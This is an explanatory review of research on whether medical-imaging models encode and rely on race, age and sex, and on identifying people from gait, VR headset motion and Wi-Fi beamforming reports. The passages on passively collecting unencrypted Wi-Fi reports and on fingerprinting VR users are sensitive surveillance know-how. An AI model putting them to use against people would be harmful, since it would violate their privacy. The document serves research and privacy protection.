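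An AUC well above 0.5 therefore shows that an attribute and an image are statistically linked in a particular set of patients. To conclude that the link is biological, a researcher needs at least to show that it holds at hospitals with different equipment and patients, and that it remains when the likely confounders are fixed. Preferably, the researcher would also identify the feature of the body that produces it. The link between race and chest X-rays clearly holds across hospitals. It has also been partly tested against confounders, since an AUC of 0.99 with the machine, voltage and exposure fixed is hard to attribute to those settings. The bodily feature that produces it has not been identified. The link with insurance has not yet been tested even across hospitals, because Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues trained and tested on each hospital's images separately.

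## Whether diagnostic models use the race, age and sex they encode

Models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays wrongly call sick people healthy more often in some groups than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured this in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a collection from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). Each network predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that the X-ray shows none of them. Predicting "no finding" for someone who has a disease is underdiagnosis. If a clinic used the network to decide who should see a doctor first, that patient would go to the back of the queue.

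On MIMIC-CXR, the networks underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people with Medicaid more often than others. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and on the combined data. On the NIH images, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but few of the images were of patients that old, and the hospital admits only people whose illness its doctors are studying.

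The networks received only the images, with no record of anyone's race, age or sex. They may have inferred these attributes and relied on them. But the labels could also be the problem, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and doctors miss disease more often in some groups.

The groups whose sick members the networks most often labelled healthy were generally also the groups whose healthy members they least often labelled sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that random error would raise both rates, so something must be pushing the results for these groups towards "healthy". Higher scores for "no finding" would have this effect, even if the network separated sick from healthy as well in these groups as in any other. Because the same threshold applies to everybody, more of a high-scoring group's sick patients would land above it and fewer of its healthy patients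 below it. The scores could be higher because the network recognises the group, or simply because its members are younger and less seriously ill.

### What a probe for race shows

In *Reading Race*, an early version of the study by Gichoya's team, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR. A linear probe on the network's representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They had reasoned that such a result would suggest the network had implicitly learned to recognise race, and they concluded that diagnostic models probably pick up cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

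That conclusion assumes that a model uses the attributes it encodes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that the probe result is weak evidence for it. They ran the same test on CheXpert with four networks of the same design, two of which had learned nothing about disease.

| What the network had learned before the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
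|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe read race from the ImageNet network, which was never trained on X-rays, almost exactly as well as from the disease networks. Learning to diagnose disease therefore can't be what made race readable. Random weights also preserved much of the information, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. Results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet network and both disease networks. All these networks encode race and sex, but the probe results are not evidence that diagnosis relies on either.

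Glocker and colleagues use an example of colours and shapes to explain how a network can encode an attribute without using it. In a numerical version of the example, a network computes two features of an object, $c+s$ and $c-s$, where $c$ stands for its colour and $s$ for its shape. To report the colour, the final layer adds the features and gets $2c$, so the shape cancels. A probe for shape subtracts them and gets $2s$, so it recovers the shape perfectly even though shape has no effect on the network's answer. If the final layer gave the features unequal weights, the answer would depend partly on shape, but the probe would perform the same.

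### Comparing like with like

Glocker and colleagues next asked whether the networks caused the gaps between racial groups. They set each threshold so that the false positive rate over all patients was 20%. For "no finding", this means that the network classified 20% of sick patients as healthy. The rate among Black patients was about 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR.

But Black patients in these collections are also younger than the others, by 5 to 8 years on average in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years in MIMIC-CXR, and their X-rays more often show no disease. To correct for this, the researchers resampled the test set without retraining the networks. They drew some patients more than once and others not at all, so that the racial groups were equal in number and had similar ages and rates of disease.

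Suppose a network misses disease in 30% of sick patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of the sick Black patients but only 40% of the sick White patients are under 50, the network misses disease in 24% of the sick Black patients and 21% of the sick White patients. Resampling the test set so that both groups have the same ages removes this three-point gap, because it comes entirely from the difference in age.

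The results for "no finding" were similar. After resampling, the rate was close to 20% in every racial group on both collections, and on CheXpert the gap seemed to vanish. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), a reply to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, raises the same concern about the datasets. However, the correction changes the explanation of the harm without removing it, because the real Black patients at these hospitals are younger and the networks still classify more of the sick ones as healthy. The correction also doesn't rule out that the networks use age.

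The gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, remained. In both collections, the networks flagged effusion less often in Black patients, whether or not they had it. On CheXpert, the AUC was also lower for Black patients, so moving the threshold could not have fixed the problem. The gap could exist even if the networks did not use race. Only 7% of the CheXpert scans came from Black patients, and resampling cannot correct labels that are wrong more often for one group.

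Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on data from the hospital it had not trained on. The gaps stayed much the same, which they took as a sign that the test sets were responsible. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that used race as a shortcut would learn the same bias at either hospital and carry it to the other. In both collections, Black patients have effusion less often than White patients (33% against 41% of scans in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR) and receive the "no finding" label more often.

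In their most direct attempt to detect whether the disease network used race or sex, they trained a second, multitask network to predict disease, sex and race together, which forced it to encode all three strongly. They then compared its representation with that of the ordinary disease network. A network's final layer scores disease by how far a patient's representation lies along a particular direction. Race changes the disease scores if it also shifts representations along that direction, but not if it shifts them at right angles to it.

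The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the representations vary most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. The network encoded race strongly, but seemed to encode it largely separately from disease. Learning race and sex also did not improve its diagnoses. In the ordinary network, plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered towards "no finding".

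Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but they warned that their plots could miss weak effects. Statistical tests did find that Black patients' scores for effusion differed from those of other groups. Later work supports the warning. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models that had learned to match X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports. PCA plots of one of them, MedImageInsight, showed no clear pattern by sex, race or age, yet linear probes predicted these attributes with AUCs of 0.98, 0.78 and 0.87. A plot displays only a few directions, so it can miss an attribute that a probe can detect and the final layer can use.

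### Turning the encoding up and down

A stronger test changes how much of the attribute a model encodes and checks whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this by giving a diagnostic network a second output that predicts age. They trained the shared layers either to help this output, which strengthens the encoding of age, or to hinder it, which weakens the encoding. They trained five networks at each of 25 strengths of this adjustment, 125 in total, all for the same diagnosis. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict age and, as their measure of unfairness, how much the true and false positive rates varied with age.

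Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so a model that uses it is not necessarily flawed. Brown and colleagues therefore call the use of an attribute a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

The signs of their correlations are easy to misread because encoding is measured differently for age and race. The vertical axis of their plots always shows unfairness. For age, the horizontal axis shows the probe's average error in years. A larger error means the network encodes *less* about age, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation. For race, the horizontal axis shows the probe's AUC. A higher AUC means the network encodes *more* about race, so a shortcut appears as a positive correlation.

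| Diagnosis and training data | Further right on the plot | Correlation with unfairness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Less age encoded | −0.224 | More age encoding, slightly less fair |
| Effusion, age bias added | Less age encoded | −0.668 | More age encoding, much less fair |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Less age encoded | 0.116, not significant | No clear relation |
| Acne | Less age encoded | −0.177, not significant | No clear relation |
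| Enlarged heart | More race encoded | 0.469 | More race encoding, less fair |

The three effusion results used X-rays from the NIH. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. Brown and colleagues created the biased version by discarding mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the difference to 11.2 years. As they expected, the test responded strongly to this shortcut and showed no sign of one when they balanced the ages.

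The comparison between datasets is the clearest evidence that networks can encode an attribute equally well but differ in how much they use it. The researchers selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with a probe able to predict it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age among the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% among those trained on biased data.

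The result for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which compared Black and White patients in CheXpert, is good evidence that a diagnostic model can use race as a shortcut. Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so a network could reach that accuracy without whatever the ordinary one gained from race. For effusion in the original data, by contrast, weakening the encoding of age improved fairness a little but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

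The results for acne differed from those for effusion. In a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, changing the encoding of age had no systematic effect on fairness, even though all the other evidence suggested a shortcut: patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older people. The contrast with effusion should be treated cautiously, because the correlations of −0.177 and −0.224 hardly differ and only one of them is statistically significant by the usual test. But the acne model's disparities were large, and such a weak relation can explain little of them.

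When shortcut testing reduces how strongly a model encodes age, it also weakens any features in the representation that correlate with age, such as signs of worn joints or frailty. The test therefore shows that unfairness depends on age and these features together, but it cannot isolate the effect of age itself.

### Encoding and fairness across many models

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same relation on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, and many settings. For the "no finding" label, they measured the gap between groups in how often the networks called sick patients healthy. For each disease label, they measured the gap in how often the networks missed the disease. The gaps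 between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30%.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger fairness gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and fairness gap was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for "no finding" and the combination of sex and race, 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. The reported p-values imply that each correlation rests on only about 25 to 35 networks, far fewer than the total of 3,456.

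Yang and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign of shortcuts, and they state without qualification in their abstract that medical imaging AI uses them. The correlations alone cannot establish this, because the networks differed in settings such as learning rate, and a setting could strengthen the encoding of age and separately widen the gap. Brown and colleagues' design is stronger on this point because they changed the encoding directly.

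Newer models also have their largest gaps between age groups. Sourget and colleagues found clear age gaps in their six models, and smaller ones by sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, for a model that combines images and text, underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* reports underdiagnosis rates on chest CT of 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% for the comparison group.

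### Does accuracy depend on the attribute?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much diagnosis suffers when a patient attribute is removed. They ran 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images through six foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data as a starting point for many tasks, and recorded the representations. They then subtracted from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from one attribute, trained a new linear classifier on what was left, and measured how far its AUC fell for each diagnosis. They repeated this for 24 attributes, 20 of which were illnesses in the patients' records, and for ten diagnostic labels.

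Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with a probe AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either, with a probe AUC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. The strength of the statistical link between an attribute and a diagnosis in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in these drops. How strongly the models encoded the attribute predicted the drops much less well.

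These results apply only to linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model could have used them. Kim and colleagues checked five attributes with a method that also removes nonlinear traces, and the order was the same, with sex and race at the bottom.

A more serious difficulty is that measuring the fall in accuracy can miss some harmful shortcuts. A shortcut in Brown and colleagues' sense adds little to performance, so removing it would barely lower accuracy and it would score near zero. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifier after each removal, which let it switch to other features correlated with race. Their small losses show that diagnosis hardly needs linear race information, but not that the original classifier ignored it.

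Kim and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups, which is more informative. Across nine models, the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.069, about 46 times the loss from removing race. The model that depended least on race had one of the largest gaps, and one of the two that depended most on it had the smallest gap. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap, which tracked differences between groups in how common each diagnosis was. Linear use of race therefore does not seem to cause the gaps, at least those in AUC.

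### Finding a shortcut nobody can see

Even when a test detects a shortcut, a radiologist may want to know where in the image it is. This is hard for sex or race in an X-ray, because a person looking at a map of the regions that influenced the network can't tell which of them reveal the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts that needs no visible cue.

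OSCAR compares three networks: the diagnostic network under test, a second network trained to make the same diagnosis on data in which the disease is unrelated to an attribute such as sex, and a third that predicts the attribute itself. The method divides each image into regions, ranks them by their influence on each network's output, and combines the rankings over all the test images. If the network under test gives more weight to the regions that matter for predicting sex than the second network's ranking would explain, it is probably relying on sex.

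Achara and colleagues tested this on CheXpert with a very strong planted shortcut. All but 50 of the 10,000 training images showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it. In ResNet50, a standard network, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 to 0.92 after allowing for the balanced network. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. A probe for sex had a similar AUC on the most biased network (0.924) and the balanced one (0.909), although the biased network did far worse on its worst-served group. In another type of network, the probe's AUC fell more, from 0.877 to 0.758.

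The way the correlation fell also suggested whether the cue was localized or diffuse. In face photographs with a planted link between gender and hair colour, the correlation became negative as the data approached balance, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a localized cue. On X-rays it only approached zero, which suggests a diffuse cue, possibly the shadow of breast tissue. The method requires roughly aligned images and enough patients of every kind to train a balanced network. Its evidence is also correlational, because two networks can respond to the same region for different reasons.

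### Where the teams disagree

Researchers disagree less than the 2021 exchange suggests. Every team since has accepted that detecting an attribute in a model with a probe does not prove that the model uses it. Glocker's own team later found, in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, that a chest X-ray foundation model had racial and sex-related bias that could lead to unequal performance, according to HealthDay News (2023).

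The studies differ in which patients they compare. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, compared the groups as they were in the hospital's data, which is the right way to find out who is being harmed. Glocker and colleagues matched the groups for age and disease because they wanted to know whether race was the reason. This difference could reconcile their results on "no finding". Yang and colleagues found a strong correlation between how strongly networks encode sex and race and the size of the gap between White men and Black women. But Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger, so a network that relied only on age would also produce a gap between these groups. Networks with richer representations may well encode age, sex and race more strongly, which would produce the correlation even if they relied only on age.

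For effusion, the two teams' results agree more than their conclusions do. Glocker and colleagues could not remove the gap for Black patients by matching, and Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between the encoding of race and the gap. Neither result proves that the models use the race they encode.

The teams also measured gaps differently. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, which depend on how well a model ranks patients within each group. The others mainly compared error rates at a fixed threshold, which can differ even when the AUCs are equal. This may be why two of the teams got different results when they erased attributes. Kim and colleagues found that removing age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat from the representation did not narrow the age gap. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that linearly erasing age, race and sex cut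 one model's underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 from 0.167 to 0.054. Its result for race was inconclusive.

There is therefore strong evidence from direct interventions by separate teams that diagnostic models use age, which is unsurprising because age predicts disease. The evidence that they use race comes mainly from Brown and colleagues' result for cardiomegaly. That result is convincing for one diagnosis at one hospital, but it does not show that models which encode race generally rely on it.

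### Corrections that may not travel

Developers can try to close a gap during training, whatever its cause. Yang and colleagues tested five methods, including some that gave more weight to groups that were rare in the training data or on which the network performed badly, and others that used adversarial censoring. Several methods worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. For cardiomegaly, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap in miss rates between the oldest and youngest adults, and the corrected networks closed it with a similar overall AUC.

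The correction also made calibration less equal between groups, which the AUC does not measure. A model is calibrated if its stated risks match how often patients turn out to be sick, so that about 30 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 30% are sick. For "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration gaps between groups, with a correlation between the two gaps of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This trade-off is partly unavoidable, because an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration when a disease is more common in one group than another. A doctor who uses the stated risk might reasonably prefer a model with a larger fairness gap and better calibration.

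Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on images from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate at the original hospital were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. For effusion and age, fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98, so the fairest networks stayed the fairest. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

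A network that is fair at the hospital where it was trained can still underdiagnose one group more than another at a new hospital. One network, trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding", underdiagnosed men and women there at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the network on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because the gap there was already close to zero.

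Yang and colleagues tested several rules for choosing a network that would be fair at other hospitals, using only data from the original hospital and considering only networks with good overall accuracy. The best rule was to choose the network that encoded the least about the attribute. On average over 42 tests, this led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial censoring also did better on average than the other training methods. A plausible reason is that when the relation between age or race and disease changes, a network that encodes little about these attributes has less information that could distort its predictions.

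For race, this evidence comes from a single move between hospitals, because only two of the six X-ray collections in the study, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, include patients' race. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients. A hospital can follow that advice for race only if it records patients' race and has enough patients in each group to measure the model's errors.

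## Identity in gait and body movement

How a person moves depends partly on the body and partly on habit. Height and limb length limit where the head, hands and feet can go. People also settle into their own pace, posture and arm swing, mostly without noticing, so they find these habits hard to disguise. In a 1977 experiment, Cutting and Kozlowski tracked eight points on six people's bodies and showed viewers only the motion of those points. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that viewers who knew the six people picked out the right friend 38% of the time. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

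Several kinds of sensor record movement. Cameras film a person's gait, or manner of walking. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) cites studies that identified people by gait in populations of up to 62,528. Video works less well when the person is far away or partly hidden. The accelerometer in a phone or wristband measures changes in speed, so it registers the jolt of every step. A virtual-reality headset and its two hand controllers record the position and angle of the head and hands 60 to 144 times a second, because the software needs them to draw the scene. Wi-Fi equipment can detect someone who carries no device, because the body absorbs and reflects radio waves.

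Researchers have built systems that identify people from all these signals. Because these systems are trained to do so, their success shows only that the signals contain identifying information. The face classifiers trained to predict gender also encoded identity, but the best evidence that a model built for another task uses identity comes from disease detectors.

### Fifty-five thousand players of one game

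Nair and colleagues studied Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice approaching blocks in time with music. To get a place on BeatLeader, an independent leaderboard, players upload public recordings of their head and hand movements so that others can check their scores. The researchers obtained 2.7 million of these recordings, from 55,541 players, and trained a model to identify the player.

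For each block, the model received a summary of the player's movements in the second before the cut and the second after it. The summary gave the lowest, highest, average and median value of each coordinate of the head and hands, and how much each coordinate varied. The model also received 22 numbers describing the block and the cut. The model, a large collection of decision trees, learned from five minutes of movement per player.

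| Length of movement in the test | Right player named |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

Guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time. But a high score could come from something other than the way people move.

A model might, for example, recognise the session, perhaps from where in the room the player stood that day. Nair and colleagues guarded against this by training and testing on separate sessions, which were almost always on different days. That rules out cues that last only one day, but not lasting ones, such as a player's habit of standing in the same corner.

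The headset is harder to rule out. The researchers did not give the model the make of the headset, but movement data contain traces of it. In a later study, the same team used movement alone to sort players' headsets into two groups with 76.7% accuracy, and their controllers into two groups with 85.0% accuracy. Still, the players used only a little over 20 types of device. Perfectly recognising 20 equally common types would narrow 55,541 players down to about 2,800, so the type of device can explain only a small part of the result. Settings specific to an individual headset, such as its estimate of where the floor is, could explain some more. A decisive test would have people play on a headset they had not used in the training data.

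Height clearly matters, since the two most informative features were the highest points the headset reached before and after the cut. The next six reflected the player's reach. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features provide about 12 bits, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart, but singling out one person among 55,541 takes nearly 16. Body measurements accounted for 22.9% of the information the model gained from its features, movement for 73.9%, and the description of the block and cut for the rest. The categories of body and movement overlap, because a hand's average position during a swing depends on arm length as well as technique. Still, body size alone is unlikely to explain the result. Body size may well explain an earlier result, in which another team identified 511 people with 95% accuracy while they simply watched videos in a headset.

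The model recognised players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, but did much worse on those with five or fewer. Nair and colleagues think that practice makes a player's style more distinctive and more consistent. The training samples for regular players could also come from many sessions instead of one or two, which may have helped. All these results come from a single game in which everyone responds to the same kind of prompt, so they may not hold for people who are talking or looking around in virtual reality.

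### From who a player is to what a player is like

Nair, Rack and colleagues followed up with *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), for which they surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, health and habits. They tried to predict 50 of the answers from recordings of play. For each attribute, they divided players into two groups, such as old and young, and tested the model on players it had not trained on, so recognising a familiar player could not help. The model received 7 to 17 seconds of each recording, depending on the headset's frame rate, and the researchers averaged its predictions over up to 100 recordings per player.

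The model was right about height for 86.7% of players, weight for 85.0%, country for 81.7%, age for 78.3%, ethnicity for 70.0%, income for 68.8% and sex for 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the usual statistical test, 41 of the 50 attributes were predictable.

Some of these figures overstate how well the model performs. For numerical attributes such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle of the range, which made the two groups easier to tell apart and left only 191 players for height. With 50 attributes, two or three would pass the test by chance, and political orientation, at 58.0%, only just passed. The researchers report much stronger statistics for single recordings, but they count up to 100 recordings of one player as independent evidence.

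Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inferred some attributes indirectly. Marital status and employment, for instance, probably don't affect how someone swings a virtual sabre, but both depend on age. The model might therefore do worse in a population where age and marriage are less closely linked.

Research on this subject has grown quickly. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a survey of motion privacy in virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, covers 134 papers, 100 of them published since August 2022. In 62 of the papers, researchers tested ways to extract private information. They tried to recognise people in 49 of these and to infer demographic attributes in only eight. The imbalance is weak evidence of which task is harder, since a researcher can often turn one kind of model into the other just by replacing the labels.

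### Walking through a Wi-Fi signal

*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) identified people from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi. Many modern routers aim their signal at each connected device. To do this, the router sends a known test signal, and the device measures how it arrived and broadcasts a compressed report. Anyone who walks nearby changes how the signal arrives, and so changes the report. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone within range can collect them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and without the network's password.

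A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 volunteers and got usable reports for 161 of them. Each volunteer walked through the signal 40 times at a normal pace, taking about four seconds per walk on average. A neural network trained on 80% of the walks identified the right person in 99.5% of the rest.

To check that the network was recognising people and not some change in the room between appointments, Todt and colleagues tested it on recordings of the empty room. If the network had relied on changes in the room, it would have linked each of these recordings to the volunteer who came just before or just after. Its top two guesses included one of those two volunteers only 2.34% of the time, which is close to chance.

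This check cannot rule out an effect from clothes and shoes, because they leave the room with the person. Volunteers took part for an hour at most, so they probably wore the same outfit for the training and test walks. Nair and colleagues tested almost all their players on a different day. The Wi-Fi result needs the same kind of test to establish how long a person remains recognisable. Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question.

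The network still recognised people reliably when they wore a backpack or carried a crate, and somewhat less well when they hurried or went through a turnstile. But when it was trained on reports from a device in one position, its accuracy on reports from the other three positions was below 5%. Even between two antennas in the same place but at different heights, accuracy was at best a little over 25%. The network had evidently learned how each person disturbs one signal path rather than a general description of their gait.

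An eavesdropper would therefore need earlier recordings of the same person at the same spot, and a way to label them. Todt and colleagues suggest that the person's phone could provide the label. Someone who usually carries a phone past a café could then still be recognised at the café when they leave the phone at home on the way to a protest. However, the network can only identify people in its training data, so it would mislabel every stranger as one of them.

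### When a disease detector recognises the patient

Researchers also train models to detect illness from movement and voice. In a typical study, volunteers with and without Parkinson's disease each use a phone to make many recordings of themselves speaking, tapping the screen or walking. All of one person's recordings have the same diagnosis, so a model can get the answer right either by detecting the disease or by recognising the person and recalling the diagnosis. In this problem, called identity confounding, training rewards the model for identifying people even though nobody asks it to.

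Recognizing people helps a model in a test only if the same people were in its training data, which depends on how the researcher splits the data. In a split by recording, each recording is assigned at random to the training or test set, so most people end up in both. A split by person keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way that data from the clinic will. A diagnostic app is for people who do not yet have a diagnosis, so its developers should test it on people who are not in the training data. Yet Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used repeated recordings for diagnosis and found that 28 had split the data by recording.

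Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure how much a diagnostic model relies on recognising people. They shuffle the diagnoses between people but keep the same diagnosis on all of one person's recordings. Then they split the data by recording, train a new model and test it. Because the shuffled diagnoses don't reflect who has the disease, a model that still scores well must be recognising people.

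In an invented dataset, eight people each make four recordings, and a phone measures their step length in each one. Step length is unrelated to the disease, but each person's stays within half a centimetre of their usual value. The model finds the training recording with the closest step length and copies its diagnosis.

| Person | Usual step length | Real diagnosis | Shuffled diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
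| A | 50 cm | Healthy | Parkinson's |
| B | 54 cm | Parkinson's | Healthy |
| C | 62 cm | Parkinson's | Healthy |
| D | 66 cm | Parkinson's | Parkinson's |
| E | 74 cm | Healthy | Parkinson's |
| F | 78 cm | Healthy | Healthy |
| G | 86 cm | Healthy | Parkinson's |
| H | 90 cm | Parkinson's | Healthy |

Suppose the researcher splits by recording and puts two of each person's recordings in each of the training and test sets. The training recording closest to each test recording always comes from the same person, so the model gets all 16 test recordings right and appears to detect Parkinson's disease perfectly.

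Now suppose she splits the data by person, leaving out one person at a time. The model has to copy the diagnosis of whichever other person has the most similar step length. It is right about C, D, E and F and wrong about A, B, G and H, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

If she shuffles the diagnoses as in the last column and splits by recording again, the model still gets all 16 right, because each person's training recordings have the same made-up diagnosis as their test recordings. Any other shuffle would give the same result. So the original perfect score was not evidence that the model could detect the disease.

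The researcher must shuffle diagnoses between people, not between single recordings. If A's four recordings had mixed diagnoses, recognising A would no longer help the model, the score would fall to about 50%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model was not relying on identity.

### What shuffling found in real data

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a large Parkinson's study that collected data through a phone app. They took voice recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 without it, each of whom had contributed at least 100. Models trained on shuffled diagnoses had an average AUC of about 0.95. The model trained on the real diagnoses did no better than a typical model trained on shuffled ones, so it had probably learned little or nothing about the disease.

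Screen tapping gave a more encouraging result. Models trained on shuffled diagnoses again scored well above 0.5, but the model trained on the real diagnoses beat nearly all of them, which suggests that it had learned something about Parkinson's as well as about the individual participants.

The shuffled scores fell when the researchers included more volunteers, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping. They say this is because it is harder to recognise one person among many. But to reach those numbers, they also lowered the minimum number of recordings per volunteer from 100 to 10. Having fewer examples of each person would also make recognition harder, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

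The test provides unusually direct evidence that models use a hidden attribute. A model that scores 0.95 on fictional diagnoses must be using identity, or something equivalent to it, because nothing else in the data could produce that score. The evidence is less direct for the model trained on real diagnoses. Identity could have produced its score, but if the data also contain signs of the disease, the model might have used those instead. When shuffled scores are close to perfect, as in the invented example, the test also can't reveal a real disease signal, because a model trained on real diagnoses could hardly score higher. The test is good for exposing misleading results, but only a split by person shows how well the model would do on new patients.

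*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* disputes that splitting by person is the remedy. It argues that such a split makes the test data systematically different from the training data, which violates an assumption behind the usual estimates of accuracy. In the invented dataset, for example, leaving out H means testing the model on longer steps than any in its training data. With few volunteers, a split by person can make a promising method look bad. But new patients also differ from the volunteers, so the low score is a fair warning about how that model would perform in a clinic. Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend recruiting more people. They also found that poor learning from too few people could not by itself explain the difference in scores between the two kinds of split. Splitting by recording can make sense for a different purpose, such as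 tracking the symptoms of a patient whose earlier recordings were used to train the model.

Later work found the same problem in other movement data. In a 2021 study, *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers to tell autistic children from others by their movements and found signs that splitting by recording inflated the accuracy. Classifiers trained to identify the individual child instead were 100% accurate. Shuffling the diagnoses confirmed that identity caused at least some of the inflation. A 2023 tutorial for health researchers, *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, still warns against splitting by recording, which suggests that the mistake persisted. However, the figure of 28 papers in 62 dates from 2017 and may no longer reflect current practice.

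### What masking achieves and costs

Developers who want to stop a disease detector from exploiting identity can at least test it properly, but players who have to share movement data need a different kind of protection. The usual proposal is to alter the data before anyone else sees it. The simplest methods add random noise, smooth the path of the head and hands, or drop some frames.

Adding random noise to a headset's recorded height does little to hide the player's average head height, which is one of the cues to identity. Suppose a program shifts the recorded height up or down in every frame by an independent random amount, typically about 5 cm. A 100-second recording at 60 frames a second has 6,000 frames, and averaging them typically reduces the error to less than a millimetre. Smoothing the data doesn't hide the average height either.

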